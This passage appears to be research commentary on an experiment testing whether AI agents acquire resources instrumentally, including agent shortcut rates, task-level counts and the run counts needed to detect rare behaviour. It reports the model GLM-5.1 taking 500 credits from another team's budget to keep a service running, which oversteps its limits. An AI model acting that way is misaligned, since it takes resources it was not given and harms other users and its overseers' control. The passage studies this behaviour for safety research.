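In two versions, the rules allowed the shortcut. Agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it did not. An agent that valued taking credits for its own sake would have had the same reason to take them in both versions, so the result suggests that agents usually took the shortcut for instrumental reasons.

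These results do not show that the same subgoal serves many objectives, because the seven tasks differ in their tools, rules and shortcuts as well as their objectives. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, possibly because of their objectives or because their shortcuts were easier to use. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to keep a service running. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1's choice shows one model acquiring resources for one objective. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note, evidence that an action is instrumental within a task does not by itself establish convergence across final goals.

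Their cloud-computing task could be adapted to test this. Experimenters could keep the same accounts, credits and rules but assign the agent different tasks, including some that need no extra credits. But this would vary only the assigned tasks, not the model's final goals. A model that has learned to respect other people's budgets would do so in every task, so a low count might reflect that value and be weak evidence of how useful the credits were. To vary the final goals, experimenters would need to train copies of the model on different objectives and put them in the same environment.

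They would also need many more runs. If an agent took the credits 5% of the time whatever its objective, three runs per objective would miss the behaviour for about 86% of objectives. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once for a given objective.
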